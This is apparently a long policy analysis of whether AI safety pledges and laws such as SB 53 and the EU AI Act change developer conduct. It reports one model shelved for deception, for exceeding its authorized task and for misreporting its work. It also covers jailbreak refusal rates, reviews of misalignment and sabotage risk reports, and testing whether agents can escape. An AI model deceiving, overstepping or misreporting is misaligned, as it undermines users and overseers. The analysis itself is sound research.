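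Two of the findings do bear on the pledge, though. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Yet the companies had agreed in Seoul that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". They had also agreed to give public reasons for any change in their approach, but Stelling and colleagues found that some had since weakened their commitments without clear justification. That appears to break the pledge, and counting published frameworks would not reveal it.

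The vague thresholds also make it nearly impossible to tell whether a company has broken its promise not to deploy a dangerous model. Each company sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it.

### Scoring the White House pledges

In July 2023, four months before the Bletchley summit, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

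The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, so the wording of the pledges left a good deal of room for interpretation. They settled the remaining scores in discussion with their co-authors.

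The companies' average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing safety information with the government, through their agreements with the US safety institute.

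A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company might protect its model weights well without disclosing how. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they note that at least one company met each of the indicators on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

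Some of the high scores are no more informative. The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-made audio and images, but half the companies made no models that generate either, and most of those companies got the points automatically. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, but they would almost certainly have done this without White House involvement, because they have commercial reasons to advertise those capabilities.

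### What treaties achieve

Researchers have studied promises between states for much longer than promises about AI. In 2022, Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law, and his colleagues published a review of every quantitative study they could find on whether treaties work. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies, of which 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically, as Hoffman's co-author told Nautilus. The combined analysis covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

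Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They report no measurable benefit in the other five fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Some treaties may have done harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour, possibly because repressive governments signed it for the diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

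Outside trade and finance, the only feature of treaty design that seemed to help was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty body. Mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. None of the AI summits created an enforcement mechanism, so on this evidence we should expect little from their declarations. The review also found signs that treaties achieve less when more countries negotiate them, perhaps because each country weakens the text a little. That would suggest that the Seoul declaration, agreed by a small group of leaders, will achieve more than the New Delhi declaration, which had 91 endorsers.

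The review covers binding treaties, however, so a better comparison for a summit pledge may be the World Health Organization's voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports on interviews about four high-income countries, conducted four years after governments adopted the code. Most interviewees knew of no significant policy change that had resulted directly from it. An earlier round of the same research, 11 months after adoption, produced similar results.

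In his account for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman reports that treaties appeared to have their largest effects when they were signed. The effects were much smaller at ratification and had disappeared by the time a treaty came into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing change how governments think, and that this may matter more than the legal obligations that follow. If so, a summit declaration could have much of a treaty's effect without the years of ratification.

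### Signing what you already intend to do

Treaties may not cause the changes that appear when governments sign them. A government often signs a treaty because it has already decided to change its policy. In that case, comparing its conduct before and after signing overstates the treaty's effect, because the change was coming anyway. When Britain declined to sign in Paris, the prime minister's spokesperson was unusually frank about how it chooses, telling Reuters that the country would "only ever sign up to initiatives" that served its national interest.

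This kind of selection can make a nearly useless pledge look very effective. Suppose that ten of 20 companies already plan to publish a safety framework and ten don't. Nine of the ten with plans sign a pledge to publish, because it requires nothing new of them, and three of the other ten sign too. All ten companies with plans publish, and the pledge persuades one of the three other signatories to publish as well.

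| | Companies | Published | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| Did not sign | 8 | 1 | 13% |

The pledge changed the behaviour of only one company, though a reader comparing the two rows would conclude that signing makes a company over six times as likely to publish.

The real pledges show signs of the same problem. The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments averaged 69 percent in Wang and colleagues' scoring, against 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later. The researchers suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. When OpenAI signed in Seoul, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quoted the company's vice-president for global affairs, who mentioned the framework it had adopted the year before. When Anthropic and OpenAI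 promised in New Delhi to publish data on how people use AI, both had already done so in 2025.

Companies may pledge to do what they already planned, so to show that a pledge had an effect, we need evidence that signatories did something they would not otherwise have done, or did it sooner. The Seoul deadline provides some evidence of this. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and xAI had no published framework when they signed, and all five released one in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit or as it opened. That timing is hard to explain without the pledge. Some of them might have published eventually anyway, and xAI's framework was only a draft, but this is better evidence of influence than anything in the declarations that governments signed.

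### What a summit can take credit for

Defenders of the summits argue that the meetings produced shared reports, working contacts between governments and a public standard for judging companies. They rarely claim that a declaration restrains anyone directly. Some of the benefits they cite are well supported.

Bengio's science report has the clearest link to a summit. Governments agreed to it at Bletchley, and the first version was ready for the next summit. Individual researchers could have written something similar, but probably not with the backing of so many governments, including China's.

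The safety institutes are harder to credit to Bletchley. Britain built its institute out of a government taskforce that predated the summit, and much of the American institute's work followed from President Biden's executive order. The summit gave both governments a deadline for announcing something, which may have hurried them. Singh credits Seoul with linking the institutes into a network, which still exists under its new name. But the British and American institutes had agreed to work together the month before Seoul, so their joint tests of new models probably didn't depend on that summit.

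Critics have publicly judged companies against their pledges, most visibly Google. On 25 March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. It published a short one 22 days later and details of specific tests on 28 April. In Fortune (2025), within weeks of the release, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, cited Google's pledges to the White House and the G7. TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter in August accusing Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

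Google had a better defence than the lawmakers' letter allowed. In Seoul, companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and to explain how outsiders were involved in assessing the risks, but the commitments set no deadline for either. Google also called the model's first release "experimental", though it gave the model to all its free users within days. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, and OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

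The pressure did lead Google to tell TIME that it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK's AI Security Institute, but only after releasing the model publicly. Google had earlier failed to answer when a journalist asked whether it had shared the model with governments for testing. Without the Seoul pledge, the parliamentarians would have had less reason to expect an answer.

The British government, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, was less willing to use the standard it had helped to create. In July 2025 a member of parliament asked what assessment ministers had made of Google's compliance. The minister replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", but she did not say whether Google had (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). Britain left campaigners and the press to judge whether companies had complied, whereas California now has penalties for companies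 that break a published framework.

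## Whether compliance makes AI safer

California can fine a company that breaks its published safety framework, but a company can follow its framework fully and remain as dangerous as before. Its compliance may be symbolic, the rule may cover the wrong activity, or the required safeguards may be too weak for the models they cover. Risky activity may also move to companies the rule doesn't cover.

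### Who decides what counts as obeying

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the best-known account of symbolic compliance by studying US civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as what the law required. Judges gradually accepted these measures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so the companies being regulated helped define what counted as compliance.

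*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested this account on 1,024 federal court opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred to such policies and offices more often over time. But some of what employers set up did help. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) studied 708 American workplaces over three decades and found that making particular people responsible for bringing women and Black employees into management worked better than diversity training, which did little.

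AI laws are open to the same process because they let developers write the plans that bind them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws, and the company names it as its official framework under California's SB 53. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond the law.

In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking a promise in its Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI broke a similar promise today, it could argue that SB 53 only requires it to follow a different document, though a false public statement about its safety practices might still violate the law.

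A company might stop publishing ambitious targets if it could be fined for missing them. Keeping those targets is an innocent reason to write a separate legal document, but the law then enforces only the less ambitious plan. In OpenAI's legal framework, most of the risk levels for loss of control "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially", so a regulator would struggle to prove that the company had ignored one.

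### Sincere compliance that misses the danger

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test that didn't use them. A rule requiring those safeguards on every public model would therefore not have stopped the attack, even with perfect compliance.

OpenAI's legal framework has a similar gap. It covers released models, but covers models in internal use only "in some cases". OpenAI has since required models to pass an alignment test, which checks whether a model keeps to what its developer and users want, before employees can use them. This requirement addresses the danger better than many legal duties do.

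A rule can also push activity towards developers it doesn't cover. Suppose covered developers account for 80 units of risk and uncovered ones for 20, and a new rule halves the risk of everything the covered developers still do. If no activity moves, the total falls from 100 to 60. If a quarter of the covered activity moves to developers whose systems are twice as risky as the covered developers' were before the rule, the total falls only to 90. If a third moves, the total stays at 100.

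There is little evidence yet on how much AI activity moves this way. A rival that the policy doesn't cover can also lead other developers to weaken their safeguards, even if it takes none of their customers. In April 2025, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025).

Even safeguards in the right place may be too weak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests with requests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of them, and the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent. Despite this improvement, if each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance should be lower because OpenAI has other defences, including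 filters and extra limits on suspicious accounts.

Astra is also much better at hacking. It was the first model OpenAI placed in its "critical" category for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra failed to refuse about a fifth as often as the older model, so if each failure could do five times as much damage, the expected damage would be about the same. Both models might satisfy a law that required only "reasonable safeguards".

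### A test with simulated managers

*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) examines how an organization can use a framework properly without reducing risk. It applies the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST published in 2023, to an imaginary consumer lender. A language model, GPT-5.5, played four people at the lender: a top executive, the executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager and the person responsible for the AI system.

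Each simulated person dealt with two AI systems. One was a conventional model that scored loan risk, and the other was a "copilot", a chatbot-style assistant that helped staff assess applications. Each system came with three problems: a weakly justified decision against a borrower, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, and staff who had come to rely on the system too much. The researchers ran each of the 24 combinations five times, for 120 responses.

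A language model then scored every response against a fixed rubric. A response had "governance value" if the proposed work would help the lender see a problem, assign responsibility or correct a fault. Producing documents or holding meetings earned no credit by itself. The rubric also treated every step from a warning to a decision as necessary, so a clear division of responsibility couldn't make up for having nobody with the authority to act.

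A response counted as reducing risk only if it also had a concrete way of making harm less likely or less severe. For example, a manager's report on overreliance might have governance value if it reached an executive who could change the rules. It would reduce risk only if the executive then made a change such as requiring staff to record their own reasons before seeing the copilot's.

| Responses | Governance value | Risk reduction |
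|---|---|---|
| All | 57 of 120 | 22 of 120 |
| Loan-scoring model | 27 of 60 | 17 of 60 |
| Copilot | 30 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| Copilot, staff relying on it too much | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

All 120 responses got full marks for understanding the assigned role and turning the framework into suitable tasks, but their governance value depended on the role's authority. All 30 of the top executive's responses had governance value, compared with 18 of the business executive's, six of the middle manager's and three of the system owner's. People close to a system may notice a problem first but be unable to stop others from using the system.

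The copilot's result may be poor because much of its risk comes from how people use it, whereas a scoring model has thresholds and error rates that a manager can adjust.

The method can't show how often real companies reduce risk, because no real managers took part. A language model wrote the answers, and a separate automated step scored them. Simons and Broniatowski studied only lending and describe their scoring as a diagnostic aid, not a validated measurement. The main result is also partly built into the rubric. Risk reduction required governance value plus something more, so it could hardly have been easier to achieve than governance value alone. The large gap between the two systems is more interesting because the rubric didn't dictate it. Researchers could check whether employees at a real AI company who find a dangerous behaviour can get a release stopped.

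### Low risk without strong safeguards

In August 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means acting on goals their developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

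METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

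Limited ability is a poor reason to credit a policy with low risk. In a simple model, the chance of a catastrophe is:

risk = C × M × F

C is the chance that a model is capable of causing the catastrophe, M is the chance that it would try if it could, and F is the chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The table uses invented numbers for a policy that cuts F from 50 to 25 percent, with M fixed at 10 percent.

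| Chance that the model is capable | Risk without the policy | Risk with the policy | Risk prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.025% | 0.025 points |
| 20% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |

With weak models, risk is low whether or not the policy exists. With stronger models, risk is 20 times as high, but the policy works just as well and prevents 20 times as much risk. Someone who judged the policy by the level of risk would call it a success in the first row and a failure in the second, even though it prevents more risk in the second.

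The limited abilities of AI models may soon stop being a reason to think the risk is low. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic's report partly because the models' abilities were limited. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk was low, this time from AI that speeds up research. But it found it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow.

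### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A change in a developer's conduct is better evidence of a policy's effect than a low level of risk is, but the cause of the change may still be unclear. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that it did worse than the previous model on two tests, which covered staying within its authorized task and reporting what it had done.

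A developer tested a model, disliked the result and gave up a planned launch. Advocates of testing rules hope for decisions like this, but at least four causes could explain it.

| Possible cause | Why it might explain the decision | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 makes OpenAI follow a published framework, and the EU could impose fines from August | SB 53 was already in force in February, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex despite its framework's wording |
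| Company standards | The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests | OpenAI's leaders can reject their safety advisers' recommendations |
| Public pressure | The decision came about ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra safe enough to release during those weeks |
| Commercial motives | Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions or misreports its work | A delay gives rivals a chance to win customers |

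When OpenAI explained its earlier delays to GPT-6 Astra, it credited its own *Preparedness Framework* and lessons from the break-in, and mentioned no law. By April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, the framework already barred the release of models with "high" capabilities until the company had sufficiently reduced the risks. But a company has reason to present caution as its own choice, so OpenAI's omission of the law is weak evidence that the law played no part.

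OpenAI was under pressure from several sources. After the break-in, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Another attack could have damaged those sales. The chief executives of both companies had also joined a call in September for slower AI development and stronger safety measures (The Irish Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), so launching a more deceptive model a month later would have been embarrassing.

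The effect of a law on a decision like this is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(shelved | law) − P(shelved | no law)

If OpenAI had a 90 percent chance of shelving the model with SB 53 and an 80 percent chance without it, the law raised the chance by ten percentage points. Removing any one of the four causes might lower the chance only to 80 percent, while removing all four might lower it to 5 percent. In that case, SB 53 would not account for the whole decision, but laws and public pressure would still have made a difference.

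### Comparisons that could separate the causes

A comparison of developers' conduct before and after a deadline works best if nothing else important happens at the same time. The EU's deadline of 2 August 2026 is a bad choice because Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in 17 days earlier. A researcher who saw more caution in August couldn't tell whether the EU's new powers or the break-in had caused it. SB 53's start on 1 January 2026 is a better choice. The "before" period should end well ahead of a deadline, because developers may prepare early.

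Researchers can also compare companies that a law covers with companies that it doesn't. Suppose the share of new models that outsiders test before release rises from 40 to 70 percent among covered companies and from 20 to 35 percent among the others. The law's estimated effect is the 30-point rise minus the 15-point rise, or 15 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any influence that affects both groups equally, such as public alarm after an incident.

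However, the AI companies covered by the law are a few very large ones, and the public watches them more closely than their smaller rivals. An incident could therefore make them more cautious than their rivals, and researchers using the method would wrongly credit the law with the extra caution. Suitable data are also scarce. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but all four are large enough for SB 53 to cover them, so there was no uncovered group to compare them with.

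In August, OpenAI paused some of its work on models, while Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were strong enough for it to continue. SB 53 covered both companies, so the law alone can't explain the difference. OpenAI's recent break-in and its finding that Astra might have critical hacking abilities are more likely reasons. Two companies are too few to settle the matter, but the contrast weakens the case for giving the law most of the credit.

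Comparing jurisdictions is difficult because developers usually sell much the same model everywhere. If a model is equally safe in France and Texas, the EU's law may have changed it for both places or for neither. Researchers can learn more from a requirement that only one jurisdiction imposes. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI dropped harmful manipulation, such as using AI to interfere in elections, from the main risks in its own framework. The EU's code of practice covers harmful manipulation, and the topic reappears in the framework that OpenAI wrote for legal purposes.

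The EU's rules very probably explain why manipulation returned to the document, since OpenAI had shown that it would leave the topic out if it could. But the company still calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. So there is much less evidence that the EU changed the models than that it changed the document. This comparison isolates the effect of law far better than the GPT-6.1 Astra decision does, though it concerns a less impressive change.

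### American mines and their investors

Disclosure rules can reduce harm, and researchers have measured this effect in American mining. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public on a government website, so the law only brought them to the attention of more people, especially investors.

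Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners reported to the SEC with mines whose owners didn't, before and after the disclosure rule took effect. They estimated that the rule reduced citations for safety violations by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9 percent, which suggests that the mines changed how they operated and didn't just improve their paperwork. The result is encouraging for laws like SB 53, especially after Hoffman's review, which found no detectable benefit from transparency mechanisms in treaties.

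As with Hugging Face, another event could explain the change at the mines. In April 2010, three months before Dodd-Frank became law, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Any industry-wide increase in caution would have affected both groups of mines, so comparing them removes its effect. Pressure aimed only at publicly traded companies, like the owner of Upper Big Branch, could still have distorted the result. The researchers found further evidence that the wider spread of the information was the more likely cause.

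Researchers could measure the rule's effect because the US has thousands of mines, the rule covered only some of them, and all mines had to report injuries to the same federal agency. Injuries are also common. If a group of mines had 10,000 injuries a year, chance alone would typically move the total by about 100, so a 13 percent fall, or 1,300 injuries, would stand out.

Nobody can count AI catastrophes in this way, because none has happened. Lesser incidents do happen, but one company's count is still too small. A 13 percent fall in OpenAI's roughly 80 losses of control during testing would leave about 70, and chance could easily produce a change of that size. Researchers would need counts from many developers, using the same definition, and some measure of how much testing each did.

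## Later-stage indicators and how to use them

Nobody yet has incident counts good enough to show that an AI policy reduced harm, so a funder choosing grants in 2027 will have to rely on later-stage indicators. These are measurable signs that appear after enactment, such as filled posts or corrected faults. The table lists nine, roughly in the order a working policy would produce them. The delays are counted from enactment and are rough estimates based on the policies of 2023 to 2026.

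| Indicator | Data source | Typical delay | How people can game it | What it fails to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving provisions | Bill texts, amendments, repeals | Days, then a check every session | Keep the heading and weaken the wording | Whether anyone will carry them out |
| Funded posts filled | Budgets, staff lists | 6 to 18 months | Give an existing official a second title | Whether the staff can judge technical evidence |
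| Legal access to models | Statutes, testing agreements | Up to 2 years | Hand over a model too late to test it | Whether testers find anything |
| Duties in force | Start dates in the law | 3 to 48 months | Exempt existing systems | Whether companies comply |
| Reports filed | Agencies' yearly counts | 1 to 2 years | Read the definition narrowly, or file trivial reports | Whether danger grew or reporting improved |
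| Outside audits | Published audits, auditor registries | 18 months to 3 years | Pick a lenient auditor or a narrow scope | Whether the audited plan is any good |
| Violations found and corrected | Agency decisions, court files, repeat inspections | 1 to 3 years | Count trivial faults | Faults that nobody looked for |
| Releases changed or delayed | Company statements, release dates by country | Weeks to years | Credit safety for a delay with another cause | Why the company did it |
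| Independently measured safeguards | Tests by institutes and outside researchers | Months for a test, years for a trend | Train the model to pass a known test | How much harm the safeguards prevent |

A funder has to keep checking even the first row. SB 53 makes companies review and update their safety frameworks every year, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The promises California can enforce may change without any amendment to the statute. Saving a copy of each version of a framework is therefore useful.

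### Posts, auditors and delayed releases

Budget papers are public and can reveal a weak policy within months. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the governor's staffing proposals for SB 53. The emergency office would get two posts, costing $618,000 a year, compared with the three listed for helping cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations. The Department of Justice would get eight posts for SB 53, costing $2.2 million in the first year.

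In March 2026 the committee's staff recommended leaving both SB 53 funding items open. The money was for the budget year starting in July, six months after the law's requirements took effect and the same month as the Hugging Face break-in. Legislators had voted on SB 53 without an estimate of the emergency office's costs because late amendments had changed the office's duties.

A proposed post also may not have anyone doing the job yet. According to the contributor notes in Ziosi's Carnegie report, Michael Chen, one of its writers, now works at the emergency office. The office has therefore hired at least one person who knows the law well, though he may not hold either of the two posts.

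Outside audits will take longer. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists the remaining dates for the two laws Newsom signed in September. California must set criteria for independent verifiers by 1 May 2027, and its registry of auditors starts in 2029. Developers don't have to hire a verifier or an auditor. A company that volunteers may get some help in court, because a judge can consider the audit when deciding whether the company is liable for harm. But companies that expect good results are the most likely to volunteer, so we could infer little about other companies from a run of clean voluntary audits.

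What the auditors examine also matters. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the new verifiers "effectively super-auditors" because they could assess whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. That would be more useful than checking whether a company followed its own plan, but the methods are missing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audits and severe-risk evaluations in one proposed federal framework depend on methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet and will likely take years to develop. Until then, one audit that tests whether agents can escape is probably more useful than ten document reviews.

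Companies delay models for many reasons, so a delayed release isn't necessarily evidence of caution. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reports that 11 percent (about 41 models) reached the EU late or never arrived, compared with 7 percent (about 26 models) in the UK. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, caused most of the regulatory delays. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any.

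John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should take such delays into account when they design AI rules. He treated a delay as a drawback for the public, but a safety funder might count the same delay as a success. It should count as one only if the company used the time to fix something.

The GovAI data could still serve as a baseline because they end just before the EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began. If the share of late or missing models rose well above 11 percent in the following year, and companies cited safety duties as the reason, the AI Act would be a plausible cause.

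### What existing scores measure

In 2026 one researcher scored 21 prominent AI governance instruments against 29 kinds of risk. The instruments included the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and several companies' safety policies. For each risk, an instrument scored 0 if it left the risk out, 1 if it only mentioned it, 2 if it contained specific provisions and 3 if something like an audit or a penalty backed those provisions.

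The average score across all 609 combinations was 0.64 out of 3. The researcher then grouped the risks into eight categories, which gave 168 combinations. Of these, 58 percent scored 0, 30 percent scored 1 and 10 percent scored 2. Only 2 percent, or about three combinations, had provisions with enforcement.

The researcher helpfully published the excerpts and reasons behind the scores, and sensibly gave aspirations in a preamble no more than 1. But the average is hard to interpret. A law that dealt perfectly with one risk and ignored the other 28 would average 0.10, while a declaration that mentioned all 29 and required nothing would average 1.

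Voluntary policies can also outscore binding law. Anthropic's safety policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, while the EU AI Act scored 1.3, because detailed promises earn a 2 even when no outsider can enforce them. A score of 3 means only that a text provides for enforcement, and some of the AI Act's highest scores came from its checks on high-risk systems, which will not begin until December 2027 at the earliest.

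*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) studied a much larger set of 684 US federal documents. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described measures against it in any detail. The researchers caution that they measured "documentary attention". Their set mixes proposed and enacted texts, so a bill that died in committee can score as high as a statute.

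Counts of laws are even cruder. Stanford's widely used AI Index tracks legislative activity in 75 countries. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026) cites a count of US state AI laws that rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. Such a count fairly measures how busy legislators were, and it could help an advocate choose a state to work in. But it gives a deepfake law the same weight as a frontier safety law, and it doesn't fall when an agency leaves a law unenforced.

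Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) is an existing measure that gets closer to companies' conduct. It records what each company has disclosed about how it reports serious incidents. For OpenAI's reporting framework, the entry was "No information found". A funder who scored this entry as zero would be assuming that OpenAI had no framework, when it might have had one and kept it private.

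### Following commitments in North Carolina

Gaikwad and colleagues' own study, from November 2026, checks whether commitments took effect after they were published. Its title borrows two Sanskrit terms from the economist Amartya Sen, who used *niti* for formal rules and institutions and *nyaya* for what these deliver to people. Because nobody can observe the results of a policy that officials are still writing, the researchers looked at whether an affected person could find out that a government had used AI in a decision, challenge the decision and get it corrected.

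They applied this test to North Carolina's use of AI in its own agencies. They read 49 documents, 31 on North Carolina and one from each of 18 other states. Language models did a first round of coding, which people then checked. They also interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, five before the state published an AI roadmap in July 2026 and four after.

For each of the main instruments, the researchers recorded the date and whether it was in effect, enacted but not yet applicable, advisory, proposed or absent. They also separated an agency's duties from rights that a person could use, and looked for the later law, budget line, agency rule or contract needed to enforce each commitment.

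North Carolina's agencies already had to inventory their AI systems and notify people whom those systems might affect, but by its own terms, the policy requiring notice created no enforceable right. AI-specific ways to challenge or correct a decision were still only recommendations. All 25 recommendations in the roadmap had an owner and a date, but for the state's own systems, the researchers found no provision naming the law or budget line that would give people a right. One council member told them that the roadmap contains recommendations, while the budget contains mandates.

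The study's dated predictions are its most useful part for a funder because they help distinguish a slow policy from a stalled one. If North Carolina is following a planned sequence, the feedback system due in December 2026 should specify who receives a complaint and what that office can do, and a notice to benefits claimants due in March 2027 should link to an appeal. If officials are putting the work off, they will only restate their promises at each date. The study also describes a third possibility, "legitimacy before protection", in which officials cite the roadmap itself as proof that people are protected or as a reason to wait.

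A funder could apply the same test to California's November 2026 recommendations by checking whether each one has a bill, a responsible agency and a budget line by the end of the 2027 legislative session. A speech that repeats the recommendations would not count as progress.

The study covers governments that use AI, so it offers little evidence about frontier developers. The researchers did not speak to residents, and they stopped observing on 8 September 2026, before most of the roadmap's dates. They measured whether protections existed, but not whether those protections had helped anyone. They found one proposal aimed at developers, a North Carolina bill that would require reports of AI safety incidents within 72 hours, but it has not advanced since March 2025.

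### What a rise in incident reports means

Suppose companies send a state 20 incident reports in one year and 40 in the next. There may have been twice as many incidents, or companies may have reported a larger share of them.

| | Actual incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Second year, if danger doubled | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Second year, if reporting improved | 100 | 40% | 40 |

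An independent search can help to separate the two. Researchers would look for incidents without using the state's reports, by talking to victims and whistleblowers and reading court files. The state would then check how many of the incidents they found were already in its records. The calculation is:

actual incidents ≈ reports × (incidents found independently ÷ those already reported)

If researchers found 25 incidents in the second year and companies had reported five of them, the share reported would be about 20 percent, and the 40 reports would imply a total of about 200 incidents. If companies had reported ten of the 25, the share would be 40 percent and the total about 100. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

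With only 25 incidents, the estimate is rough. Five out of 25 is compatible with a true reporting share of about 9 to 39 percent, which puts the total between about 100 and 450 incidents. The estimate is also biased, because an attack on another company is harder to hide from researchers and to leave out of a report. The two lists will therefore overlap more than they would by chance, so the calculation overstates the share reported and understates the number of incidents.

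According to California's attorney general, OpenAI had made public 27 of its 80-odd incidents, or about a third if both counts use the same definition. It would be more useful to know how many of the 80-odd incidents OpenAI had reported to the emergency office, and how many SB 53 required it to report.

The public can't work that out because people can't get the contents of SB 53 incident reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). Legislators and the governor can see them, possibly with parts removed. The anonymized report due in 2027 may not settle it either, because the statute (reproduced by Counsel Stack) requires the office to omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, although the number of reports alone seems unlikely to compromise any of these.

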